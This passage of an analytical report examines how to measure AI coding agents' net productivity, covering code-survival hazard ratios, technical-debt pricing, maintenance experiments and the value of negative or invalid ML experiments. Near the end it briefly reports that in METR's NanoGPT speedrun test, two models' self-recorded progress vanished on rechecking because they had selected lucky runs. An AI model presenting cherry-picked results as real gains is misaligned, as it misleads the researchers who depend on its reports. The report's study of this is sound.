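The result for human-supervised agents comes mostly from Copilot, the only agent with a clear difference when the researchers compared code within the same repositories (hazard ratio 0.65). The estimates for the rarer agents are uncertain. Cursor's hazard ratio was 1.81 in the first study, where each pull request counted once, and 0.38 in the second, where each line counted once, but both confidence intervals included 1.

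### How single choices move the hazard ratio

The starting design in the next table counts every line once and compares code across all repositories. It leaves out generated files and vendored code (third-party code that developers copied into a project). The other rows are variations on this design.

| Design | Devin | Human-supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Keep vendored and generated files | 0.39 | 0.38 |
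| Count each pull request once | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| Count each block of added lines once | 1.56 | 0.83 |
| Leave out Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | No change |
| Require at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | Too few pull requests |
| Compare only within repositories | 1.06 | 0.81 |
| Follow a sample of lines | 1.29 | 0.67 |
| Follow the same sample by line number | 0.99 | 0.77 |

Vendored and generated files have the largest effect because projects replace them whole. About 96% of the lines in these files came from human pull requests, and most of those lines were in a single file. Excluding these files lowers the share of human-written lines that changed from 46.5% to 25.0%. A study that includes them mainly measures how often projects regenerate their files.

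One pull request largely determines Devin's result per line. It added 36,537 lines to the pdfme project, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the data, and only 4.8% of those lines changed. In Devin's 407 smaller pull requests, 37.5% of the lines changed. Devin's code therefore looks durable when each line counts once, because a few huge pull requests dominate, but short-lived when each pull request or block counts once, because the many small ones do. The first method describes the average line and the second describes the typical contribution, so neither is wrong.

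The observation window matters for the same reason. Requiring eight months of follow-up removes 142 of Devin's 412 pull requests, including the one in pdfme, and raises the hazard ratio from 0.90 to 1.70. When the researchers cut the follow-up of the remaining pull requests to 150 days, the ratio was still 1.72, so the increase came from removing pull requests rather than from following the others for longer.

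Tracking errors can make unchanged code look changed. If someone inserts a line at the top of a file, the old line 40 becomes line 41, and a tracker that relies on line numbers may count that as a change. In the sample, such a tracker reported changes to 64.5% of human-written lines, compared with 29.0% for one that recognises moved lines and renamed files. The researchers checked about 300 lines by hand and estimated that 35.9% of the changes reported by the line-number tracker were real, compared with 98.7% for the other tracker.

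Of the changes to a line's content, 18.8% affected only spacing. One commit in the lingo.dev project changed 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy a formatting check, and only 17 of those changes altered the code's structure. Counting only structural changes did not reverse any result, but it lowered the within-repository ratio for human-supervised agents from 0.81 to 0.72 and made it statistically significant.

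### Why other studies disagree

Five other studies of merged code reached conflicting conclusions. Popescu and colleagues (2026) tracked the lines in each pull request's first commit for up to three weeks. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines in 182 repositories for up to 13 months. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, counted later commits to 508 files created by agents and 508 created by people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* counted later commits to each pull request's most-changed file over 90 days. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for fixes within 30 days.

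Rahman and colleagues repeated each design on their own data, as closely as they could, and looked for a choice that changed the result.

| Study | Published result | What changes it on the Concordia data |
|---|---|---|
| Popescu and colleagues | Human-written code lasts slightly longer than code from any of five agents | Comparing within repositories: only Copilot differs, and its code lasts longer |
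| Xia and Miller | No significant difference overall (hazard ratio 1.11), but more corrections to agent code (1.49) | Classifying commits differently: 0.68 with keywords first, 1.37 with language models, neither significant |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | No agent needs more follow-up per changed line than people, and three need less | Allowing for differences between repositories: no agent differs |
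| Sawada and colleagues | Agent-created files change less often, and people make 83.2% of the later commits | Changing the unit or window: the human share moves, but people still do most of the work |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agent pull requests have 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix | Counting any change instead of fixes: the odds ratio is 0.86, not significant |

The reruns show that two studies can get different results even if the agents behaved in the same way. The original results may still be correct, because the reruns use data from different projects and periods.

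The disagreement that matters most for a net speedup is about corrections, because only corrections count as rework. Xia and Miller found that after 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. In the Concordia data, about one in four modifying commits fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person wrote the code. That estimate comes from having language models read the commits and then correcting for the models' known errors.

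The methods for identifying bug fixes differ in accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their keyword rules scored 0.38, partly because they counted the restyling commit in lingo.dev as a bug fix when its message contained "fix:". Language models scored about 0.7, as high as the agreement between two people judging the same commits. Xia and Miller's classifier, which used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, scored 0.94 in a check of 100 commits, so their finding of more corrections is still credible.

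Agent-written code can need more bug fixes than human-written code even when the overall hazard ratio is near 1, meaning that the two survive at similar rates. In Xia and Miller's data, commits for style, releases and configuration changed agent-written lines less often than human-written ones, which offset some of the additional fixes.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that fixes followed 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones, a difference of about 1.3 per 100. They used a language model, checked against human judgements, to decide whether a later pull request repaired the earlier one. If each fix takes four hours, the additional rework is only about five hours per 100 pull requests, or three minutes per pull request. The total rework could be considerably higher, because this count covers only fixes made in the first 30 days that touch one of the same files.

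*Not All Agents Are Equal* adjusts for size in a way that favours large pull requests, because it divides the later commits to one file by all the lines the pull request changed. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one 52. If one file in each later received three commits, the rates would be 0.6 commits per 100 lines for Claude Code and 5.8 for the human one. The published medians were 0.5 and 5.3, so most of the difference between them probably comes from pull request size rather than from Claude Code's changes needing less upkeep.

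### Who does the later work

Most of the evidence from 2025 shows people repairing and maintaining agent-written code. In the Concordia data, people made 87.7% of the 2,070 commits that modified agent code. The share was 88.6% for human-supervised agents and 85.7% for Devin, compared with 96.9% for human-written code. Sawada and colleagues report a similar figure for agent code, 83.2%. If agents repair and maintain their own code, this work may take few human hours.

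The 87.7% figure probably overstates the human share. Rahman and colleagues used the author's account to identify who made each change, but Codex usually works through a developer's account. Sawada and colleagues excluded Codex because it does not appear as the author of its commits. When Rahman and colleagues also counted commits that name an agent as co-author, the human share fell to 83.7%. However, some agents are not named this way, and developers may also have used agents without leaving any trace.

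In two other studies, agents did much more of the later work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the code also opened 69.6% of the pull requests that fixed it, while people opened 27.4%. They counted only verified fixes in the first month, whereas the 87.7% covers all changes over at least five months, including new features and tidying. They could also recognise Codex's pull requests from their metadata. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to lines written by agents. Their data run until May 2026 and cover only projects that used agents regularly, so the higher share may partly reflect growing use of agents for maintenance.

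Some of the work agents do on their own merged code continues the original task rather than maintaining the result. Devin's changes to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge, compared with 42 days for Copilot. In a sample of 20 such commits by Devin, 14 continued the original feature or fix, or were the next step in a series of similar pull requests. A team should count time spent on this kind of work as authoring unless it had already treated the original work as done.

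Share of commits does not equal share of hours, because one difficult fix by a person can take longer than ten quick ones by an agent. In the worked example, the column with cheaper repair and upkeep depends on the assumption that agents would take over most of the later work. These studies make that plausible for early fixes but provide less support for it in longer-term maintenance.

### What survival cannot show

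Code may stay unchanged because it works well, but Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may also avoid code they find hard to understand, and that some files may never run in production. In the online shop, the duplicate tax routine would count as long-lived code, although it is technical debt.

Survival also depends on where the code is. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files containing agent code would change later. A simple model that used only a file's size and how often it had recently changed did better than models that used the code itself. The simple model scored 0.78 and the others at most 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An agent that mostly writes test files, which change less often, will appear to produce more durable code than one that works on a frequently changed part of the product.

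The null result for Devin is weak evidence that its code lasts as long as human-written code. Only 31 repositories contained both, so the comparison could reliably detect only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13. The estimate was 1.06, with an interval from 0.41 to 2.08. If maintenance hours rose in proportion to the hazard ratio, the 5 hours of expected maintenance without AI in the worked example would become between about 2 and 10 hours with AI. The net speedup would range from 1.9 down to 1.06, so the lack of a significant difference is not a reason to assume equal maintenance hours.

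Results also vary widely between projects, which averages can hide. In the project weave, 17.2% of the lines from human-supervised agents changed, compared with 93.2% of the human-written lines. In mini-qr, 73.3% of the agents' lines and 1.3% of the human-written lines changed, though the agents had added only 30 lines. Differences in review may explain some of the variation. Xia and Miller found that the hazard ratio for a project's agent code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that the project merged without review.

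Finally, the Concordia data cover only merged code from before August 2025, so they leave out work that reviewers rejected. The agents have also changed a great deal since then, and autonomous agents that were rare or absent now write far more code. Rahman and colleagues counted about 76,000 merged pull requests from Google's agent Jules in the first half of 2026. A team with current tools can still use the methods, but it should measure its own hazard ratios.

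### Using survival to discount output

Analysts should not use a hazard ratio directly as a discount, because doing so treats every later change as a loss. In the first Concordia study, 72.0% of the agent lines and 65.5% of the human-written lines survived, and dividing the first share by the second would raise the value of agent output by 10%. If only one in four changes fixed a defect, 7.0% of the agent lines and 8.6% of the human-written lines needed a repair, and the adjustment would be less than 2%. This estimate is rough because the one-in-four share refers to commits, not lines. A team that already counts the hours spent on those repairs as rework should make no adjustment.

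Raw survival shares can also lead to the opposite conclusion from the hazard ratio. In Xia and Miller's data, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human-written lines had survived, yet the hazard ratio was slightly above 1. The agent lines were newer on average, so there had been less time for them to be changed, and the model compared them only with human-written lines in the same repository.

An analyst who still wants to use survival, for instance because a team has no record of its repair hours, can avoid the main errors by following these steps:

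- Compare agent code with human-written code from the same repositories and the same months.
- Leave out vendored and generated files.
- Follow lines through moves and renames, and check a sample of the reported changes by hand.
- Calculate the result both per line and per pull request, and state how much of the code comes from the largest pull request.
- Treat lines that are still unchanged as censored, and check whether a longer window changes which pull requests remain in the data.
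- Cluster by repository, and report the confidence interval and the smallest difference the data could detect.
- Separate bug fixes from new features and formatting, and have a person check some of the labels.
- Find out whether long-lived code is in use and whether anyone on the team understands it.

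## Estimating maintenance costs that have not yet come due

The net speedup formula requires a forecast of maintenance hours, which a team cannot get just from knowing how long its code usually survives. One way to make the forecast is to treat each known weakness in the code as a separate debt with its own principal and interest.

### Pricing a list of debts

The team starts by listing the debts. *Identification and Measurement of Technical Debt Requirements in Software Development* (2021), a literature review, describes how to calculate the principal from the number of debts to fix, the hours each takes and the cost of labour. The team estimates interest from the extra work a debt causes when someone changes the affected code and the chance that anyone will change it. That chance depends on how long a period the forecast covers.

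The table below prices three debts in the shop's statement page over three years.

| Debt | Principal | Extra hours per change | Expected changes | Expected interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate tax routine | 2 hours | 5 | 1 | 5 hours |
| No automated tests for refund totals | 6 hours | 1.5 | 8 | 12 hours |
| Confusing code in the PDF export | 10 hours | 3 | 1 | 3 hours |
| Total | 18 hours | | | 20 hours |

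The expected number of changes allows for the chance that the shop will drop the page. Suppose the tax rules have a 40% chance of changing in any year, and the page is certain to exist in the first year, 80% likely to exist in the second and 60% likely to exist in the third. The expected number of tax changes that affect the page is then 0.4 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.6), or about 1.

According to *Towards an Holistic Definition of Requirements Debt* (2019), a team should repay a debt if the principal is less than the total interest. Here the team should spend eight hours on the tax routine and the tests, and leave the PDF export alone. With the three hours of interest expected on the export, the total is 11 hours, compared with 20 if the team repays nothing. Adding all the principal to all the interest gives 38 hours, which overstates the total because a repaid debt stops accruing interest. A team that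 repays late incurs the interest up to that point as well as the principal.

Analysts often discount future maintenance hours, because an hour saved today can be put to use sooner. At a discount rate of 10% a year, an hour of work two years from now counts as 0.83 hours today. The other estimates are usually much less certain. The 2021 review states that nobody can yet give accurate values for them in practice, and recommends them mainly as an aid to reasoning. Hand-written code also carries technical debt, so the analyst needs a similar list for it.

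### How the lifetime of a feature changes the result

Suppose AI saves six hours on a feature but adds half an hour of upkeep a month, compared with writing it by hand. If the team deletes the feature after three months, it has gained 4.5 hours. After 12 months it breaks even, and after 24 months it has lost six hours. If better models halve that extra upkeep after month 6, the loss at 24 months is 1.5 hours.

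Upkeep can also grow, for instance because developers build new shortcuts on top of old ones. The last two rows of the next table assume it grows 5% a month.

| Monthly upkeep | Deleted after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at half an hour | +4.5 hours | 0 | −6 |
| Halves after month 6 | +4.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Grows by 5% a month | +4.4 | −2.0 | −16.3 |
| Grows by 5% a month, and better models halve it after month 6 | +4.4 | +0.3 | −6.8 |

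With a three-month observation window, an analyst would see almost the same gain in every row. Discounting at 10% a year makes little difference by comparison, changing the −6 in the first row to −4.9.

The team rarely knows the lifetime in advance, so it has to weight the possible lifetimes by their probability. If the feature has a 50% chance of lasting three months, a 25% chance of lasting 12 and a 25% chance of lasting 24, the expected gain with constant upkeep is 0.75 hours. An analyst who examined only features still running after two years would find a loss on every one.

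A team may also have reason to delay tidying code when it doesn't know how long the code will last. Suppose four hours of tidying would end the upkeep. If the team first waits three months to see whether the feature survives, it spends 1.5 hours on upkeep and, in the half of cases where the feature survives, another four hours on tidying. That averages 3.5 hours, slightly less than the four hours needed to tidy at once. If tidying takes only two hours, waiting averages 2.5 hours, so the team should tidy immediately.

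### What SonarQube's debt figure measures

Few teams estimate the cost of each item of technical debt separately, since a scanner can produce a total automatically. *Quantifying Technical Debt* (2023), a survey of the research, lists dozens of publications on measuring or managing technical debt. One widely used method is SQALE, which Letouzey and Ilkiewicz (2014) describe in *Managing Technical Debt with the SQALE Method*.

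An organisation that uses SQALE first defines "right code" as a list of requirements that a tool can check. It then gives each requirement a remediation function, which converts the number of violations into the time needed to fix them. Fixing badly indented lines takes very little time because a code editor can do most of the reformatting. Removing duplicated code takes longer, since a developer may have to restructure the program and write new tests. The technical debt is the total time needed to fix all violations.

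SonarQube, the scanner that the Cursor study used, is one of several tools based on SQALE, according to *Long-Term Evaluation of Technical Debt in Open-Source Software* (2020). Each of its maintainability rules has a fixing time in minutes. It also reports a ratio:

Technical debt ratio = time to fix all maintainability issues ÷ (time to write one line × number of lines)

SonarSource's SonarQube documentation, *Understanding measures and metrics*, gives an example with 122,563 minutes of technical debt, or about 255 working days, in 63,987 lines of code. At the default estimate of 30 minutes to write a line, the debt equals 6.4% of the time needed to write the code, which is rated B on a scale from A to E.

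AI makes this ratio hard to interpret. If an AI tool had written the same program in 100,000 lines, with the same debt, the ratio would fall to 4.1% and the grade would rise to an A, although developers would have more code to read. The default of 30 minutes per line is also doubtful for code that an agent writes in seconds. At ten minutes per line, the original program would have a ratio of 19.2% and a grade of C.

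The more serious problem is that fixing time measures principal, while an expected maintenance entry for code that nobody plans to tidy up should measure interest. In the statement page, the PDF export has the largest principal and the smallest interest, so a scanner that estimated fixing times correctly would still rank it as the worst of the three debts. SonarSource itself advises teams to estimate principal, interest and the probability of interest separately.

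SQALE has a second figure for the cost of leaving violations in place, which an article from Cutter Consortium calls "the interest part". It covers later bugs, extra maintenance and wasted computing. Letouzey and Ilkiewicz acknowledge that these costs are hard to estimate, and suggest giving every violation in a severity class the same symbolic penalty instead. These penalties help a team decide what to fix first, but they are not measured in hours, so they cannot go into a speedup calculation.

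SonarQube's estimate of principal would still be useful if it predicted interest well, but the evidence that it does is weak. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2019) bases the finding in its title on 33 projects. Another study, by Lenarduzzi and colleagues, found no evidence that rule violations affected how long teams took to resolve issues.

### Older evidence on what debt costs

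Asking developers how much time they lose is a more direct way to measure interest. Besker, Martini and Bosch (2019), in *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt*, surveyed 43 developers twice a week for seven weeks in 2016. In 473 reports, the developers attributed an average of 23.1% of their working time to technical debt. A few people who lost more than half their time raised this average above the median of 17.1%. Company averages ranged from 18.1% to 51.5%.

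The researchers then repeated the survey with 47 developers at a German company, who reported on 177 individual work items. The average loss was 28.5% and the median 20%. This supports the general size of the loss but not the details, since additional testing had the strongest link with lost time in the first survey and one of the weakest in the second.

Repeated reports over a few days are probably more reliable than a single guess about a whole year. An earlier survey by the same group asked for one overall estimate, and the average was 36%. The lower figures are still opinions, and developers may blame debt for work that any large program would require. If debt does take 23% of working time, removing all of it would raise output by about 30%, not counting the work of removing it. If AI-written code increased the share from 23% to 30%, output would fall by 9%, and a speedup of 1.5 would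 become 1.36.

Debt can also create more debt. On 24% of the occasions in the first survey, developers said existing debt had forced them to add new debt, though in more than half of these cases it had done so only "to a very little extent". Such growth would push upkeep towards the last two rows of the lifetime table.

Tornhill and Borg (2022) used records instead of opinions in *Code Red*. They scored 30,737 files from 39 commercial codebases with Code Health, a scale from 1 to 10 based on signs of poor design such as overly large functions and duplication. The records cover 6 to 12 months of development.

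| Average per file | Healthy (27,352 files) | Warning (3,035 files) | Alert (350 files) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported defects | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |
| Average time to resolve an issue | 130 hours | 232 hours | 292 hours |
| Longest time to resolve an issue | 252 hours | 567 hours | 2,166 hours |

Files in the worst category had 15 times as many defects as healthy ones, and issues in them took 124% longer to resolve. Tornhill and Borg argue that the cost of debt is this extra work rather than the time needed to fix the code. The most striking result for planning may be that the longest delays were about nine times as long in the worst files.

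These ratios should not be used directly in a speedup calculation. The defect counts are per file, and poorly designed files are probably longer. The times start when a developer marks an issue as in progress, so they measure elapsed time, not labour. If a commit changed several files, the full time was counted for each. Tornhill and Borg also acknowledge that causation could run the other way, since repeated bug fixes can make a file messy. Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the Code Health tool.

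The worst files were also rare. Multiplying the averages by the number of files shows that the worst files contained only about 12% of all defects, while healthy files contained more than 60%. A team that repaired every file in the worst category would therefore still have most of its defects. The Cursor study's estimate that more complex code slows later work is consistent with *Code Red*, but neither study experimented by deliberately making code worse.

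Machine learning systems have debts that a code scanner can easily miss. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that the learning code is only a small part of such a system. The rest collects data, checks it, connects components and serves the results. A model mixes all its inputs, so changing one can alter how it uses the others. Suppose the shop trains a model to detect fraud, using refund totals as one input. If a developer later corrects the refund calculation, the fraud model may get worse even though nobody changed it. Other debts include old experimental branches that remain in the code, and systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners.

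Sculley and colleagues described these problems from experience and did not measure how many hours they took. *Technical Debt in Data-Intensive Software Systems* (2019) also warned that debt in one part of a system probably creates interest in others, and said that applying principal and interest to such systems would take much more research. An AI laboratory therefore has good reason to expect this extra work but no reliable percentage to subtract for it.

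### Will better models make debt cheap?

All these figures come from a time when people did the maintenance. If models keep improving, an agent may soon fix in minutes a shortcut that would now take a developer a day. A team that tidies its code today would then have spent more time on it than necessary. On this view, it is sensible to take on more technical debt while models are improving quickly.

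The opposing argument is that agents also add debt faster than people did, and that they build on existing code, including its faults. Future maintenance therefore depends on both the amount of debt and the work needed to fix each piece of it. In the upkeep example, the feature would break even at 24 months only if better models cut monthly upkeep by two-thirds, to ten minutes, after month 6. If upkeep also grows by 5% a month, the cut must be larger.

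Cheaper code changes reduce only part of the cost of maintenance, because someone still has to notice the problem, decide that it is worth fixing and check the result. In the 2025 data on code survival, people still made most of the later changes to agent-written code. If technical debt is partly a lack of understanding, as Cunningham thought, some of it can remain after an agent tidies the shop's tax code, because the people at the shop may not understand the code any better.

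### When other developers extend AI-assisted code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on maintenance by human developers. It reports a controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without using AI. Forty worked on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI.

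AI reduced the median time in the first phase by 30.7%. In the second phase, the median time to extend the code was 136 minutes for AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for code written without AI. The 37-minute difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code. The quality of the extended code did not differ significantly either.

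The experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase, and about half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are participants' own estimates. In a second analysis, code from habitual AI users took an estimated 12.6% less time to extend, with an interval from 46% less to 33% more. If the five hours of maintenance without AI in the earlier worked example changed by the percentages at the ends of that interval, maintenance with AI would take between 2.7 and 6.6 hours. The net speedup would then be between 1.78 and 1.32, so AI would still save time overall at either end.

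The setting was also favourable to AI. Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests entered the second phase, the application was small, and each solution received one further change. Most participants used assistants from late 2024 that suggested code or answered questions. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents that make hundreds of changes to a large system.

### When agents build on their own code

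Several studies from 2026 tested agents as maintainers. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, took 1,377 tasks from four programming benchmarks. They deleted the contents of selected functions and had an agent rewrite them. The agent's version and the original human version both passed the existing tests. The same agent then attempted the same follow-on task on each version.

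In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent code than from human code, with a largest drop of 13.1 percentage points. Common complexity measures mostly did not explain the difference. More often, the agent code differed from the human code in how it checked inputs or handled errors, which the tests had not covered.

Refactoring matters most to the idea that agents will repay debt cheaply, and it also showed the largest average drop in success rate. Across four models, the success rate on 70 refactoring tasks was about 54% with human code and 46% with agent code. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and current ones would probably solve more of both. Models may also have seen the original projects during training, which would give the human code an advantage unrelated to its quality.

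*SWE-CI* (March 2026), a benchmark of long sequences of changes, also found that leading models struggled to maintain code quality over time. But such a decline could come from later tasks being harder rather than from the agent's earlier code.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) separated these explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects and tested five coding systems with two models each. Every system attempted each later task twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with its own.

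| Starting code for the later task | Number of tasks | Success after developers' changes | Success after the agent's own changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Agent's earlier changes fail some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Agent's earlier changes pass all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Success means that the new task works and all tests from earlier tasks still pass. If only the new task counts, the overall gap shrinks from 14.0 to 5.6 percentage points. This smaller gap grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third, as agents added changes.

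Nearly all of the loss came from inherited faults. When the agent's earlier code passed its tests, the agent did about as well as on the developers' code, so any disadvantage was very small at most, at least for the next task or two. The comparison is fair within each row because both columns cover the same tasks, but agents passed the earlier tests more often in the easier sequences.

The 1.9% may understate how well agents can repair faults, because the tests were hidden and nobody asked the agents to fix the earlier faults. A team whose agents can see and run the full set of tests should do better. The two models were also weaker than the best available by October.

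The two experiments may disagree less than they appear to. Pan and colleagues found the cost in behaviour that failed tests, while Patel and colleagues found it in behaviour that the tests did not cover. Neither found much evidence that complex or verbose code hindered the next agent. This supports the optimistic view for code with thorough tests and the pessimistic view for teams that let agents build on undetected faults. Pan and colleagues call the failing tests debt, but a team that already counts fixing them as rework should leave them out of expected maintenance.

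### Including future models in the calculation

An analyst who expects maintenance to take less time in the future has to decide whether to apply the reduction to hand-written code as well as AI-assisted code. In the earlier worked example, maintenance took 5 hours without AI and 6 with it, and the net speedup was 1.38. Future agents can work on hand-written code too, so if they halve all maintenance time, the totals become 17.5 hours without AI and 11.5 with it, and the net speedup is 1.52. If only the AI-assisted side gets the reduction, the net speedup is 1.74. That higher figure is correct only if the comparison is with a team that would never use AI, even for maintenance years later. Otherwise it includes an improvement that the team would have had without today's tool.

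Analysts should also subtract from the saving the cost of the time people spend checking the agents' repairs and of the computing the agents use. If they have already lowered their estimate of future upkeep because they expect models to improve, they should not raise the discount rate for the same reason, since this would count the improvement twice.

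## Counting reverted and invalid experiments

When a software team reverts a feature, it has usually wasted the hours that went into it. Researchers routinely revert most of their changes, because they can't know beforehand which ones will help. Suppose a researcher tests a new learning-rate schedule, which sets how much a model adjusts itself at each stage of training. If the test is valid and the model doesn't improve, the researcher removes the schedule but has learned that it doesn't help in this setup. If a bug kept the schedule from switching on, the score gives no information about the idea, and the team may abandon a good one.

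### Four outcomes of an experiment

| Outcome | What happens to the schedule | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | It works and the team keeps it | An improvement | Design, computing, checking and later upkeep |
| Valid but negative | It runs correctly but does not help | Information | Design, computing and checking |
| Invalid and caught | The researcher notices that it never switched on | None | The same, plus finding the bug |
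| Invalid and believed | Nobody notices, and the team rejects it | None | The same, plus later work based on the wrong result |

A calculation of net research speedup has to include the hours and computing spent on all four outcomes, both with and without AI. If the researcher fixes the bug and repeats the run, the hours and computing for both runs count, but only the second run produces a result.

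Invalid results are hardest to count when people believe them. Colleagues tend to discover a false success when they build on it, but a false failure may never be discovered because nobody has a reason to return to a rejected idea. A team can estimate how many errors it has missed by having someone independently repeat a random sample of old experiments. If 2 of 20 results are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%, though a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 1% to 32%.

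### Three speedups from one month's work

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that the researchers work the same number of hours in both cases, including time spent checking results.

| Per month | Without AI | With AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments run | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Valid experiments | 9 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Adopted results | 1.8 | 3 | 1.7 |

The speedup by runs measures how much more experimental activity the team's computers have to support. Experiment counts like the one OpenAI publishes are figures of this kind. They are poor measures of research progress, partly because careful checking inflates them. Suppose the team with AI picks six promising changes and runs each one eight more times to rule out luck. Those 48 runs would raise the speedup by runs from 4 to 8.8 without adding any results.

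The speedup by valid runs is a better guide to how fast the team tests ideas, and the speedup by adopted results is closer to how fast its models improve. But counting adopted results treats every improvement as equal. If each adopted improvement cuts training time by 1% without AI and 0.5% with it, the monthly gain falls from about 1.8% without AI to 1.5% with it.

In the example, the share of valid experiments that led to an adopted change fell from 20% to 10%. This could happen without the researchers' judgement getting worse, because when experiments take less effort, a team can sensibly try long shots it would once have skipped.

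Adopted results are also so rare that chance strongly affects their ratio. Even after a year at these rates, with about 36 adopted results against 22, a simple 95% confidence interval for the speedup would run from about 1.0 to 2.8. For valid experiments, the interval would run from about 2.7 to 4.1.

None of the three ratios includes computing costs. Suppose the researchers' time costs $16,000 a month and each run costs $500. The monthly total is $21,000 without AI and $36,000 with it. The cost of a valid experiment falls from $2,333 to $1,200, a factor of 1.9, but the cost of an adopted result rises slightly, from $11,667 to $12,000. A laboratory with plenty of spare computing might still welcome the faster progress, but one that is short of computing would get no more adopted results per dollar.

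### What a negative result is worth

Counting only adopted results gives no credit for the 27 valid negative results in the month with AI, or for the 7.2 in the month without it. If a negative result is worth a fraction v of an adopted one, the speedup is:

Speedup = (3 + 27v) ÷ (1.8 + 7.2v)

The speedup is 1.7 at v = 0, where only adopted results count, and 3.3 at v = 1, where all valid runs count equally. If a negative result is worth a tenth of an adopted one (v = 0.1), the speedup is 2.3.

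Invalid results can cancel this gain if the team mistakes them for valid ones. Suppose the team overlooks 40% of its invalid runs, so that it misses 4 a month with AI and 0.4 without it, and each missed run does half as much harm as an adopted result does good. The speedup then falls from 2.3 to 1.6, provided the hours lost to these errors are not already counted as rework.

Negative results are valuable because they narrow the search. Suppose a team has ten ideas and knows that exactly one works. If it tests five and all fail, the chance that any given untested idea works rises from 10% to 20%, provided the tests were sound.

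Suppose some tests are invalid, invalid tests always look like failures, and nobody notices that they are invalid. In the example, 10% of tests are invalid without AI, which gives a 9% chance that the team has already thrown out the idea that works. With AI, 25% are invalid, and the chance rises to 20%. More experiments therefore narrow the search reliably only if most of them are valid.

The value of a negative result also depends on what the team tested. When METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. Researchers learn much less from ruling out one more combination than from ruling out a new method.

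A team also has to record its negative results, or a colleague may repeat the same experiment a year later. Marin, an open project that trains language models, keeps a public list called *Selected Experiment Reports* that links experiments to their data and often adds a one-line conclusion. Agents could make such records easier to keep by writing up every run as they go.

### Keep-or-revert research loops

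Some agents now run experiments in a continuous loop. The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it for a few minutes and checks how well the model predicts text it has not seen. According to the newsletter *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour on one graphics processor, committing each change if the score improves and reverting it if the score gets worse.

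Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent run for two days, and that about 3% of its experiments (20 of 700) found changes that improved training. The blog Garry's List reports 29 improvements from 276 experiments, or about 11%, in a run on a larger version of the project.

With so many trials, some useless changes will look helpful by luck. If 700 changes had no effect and each had a 5% chance of passing the test anyway, the agent would keep about 35 of them. Karpathy therefore needed to check the 20 changes on a different model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that they carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. There they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This is good evidence that the changes were useful as a group, although a few could still have done nothing.

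We can't calculate a speedup from the 700 experiments because nobody measured how long Karpathy would have needed to find the same changes by hand. METR tried such a comparison using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

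METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 for model use and computing. The agents' own records showed progress for all six, but when METR repeated the measurements, the progress disappeared for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 because they had only been selecting lucky runs. The two best models still had gains, but these shrank again when the contest's maintainer judged which changes were good enough to merge.

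| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that held up in repeated tests | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of the gain in mergeable changes | about 60% | about 50% |
| Mergeable gain | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Estimated cost of the same gain by hand | $2,250 | $1,250 |

On these figures, the agents cost more than people would have. But METR thinks its setup used compute inefficiently, and its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. If people needed $10,000 for each 1% gain, Opus 4.8's mergeable gain would be worth $9,000.

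*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports a much larger search on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. Two agents carried out about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using some 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing, so this search also took some human labour.

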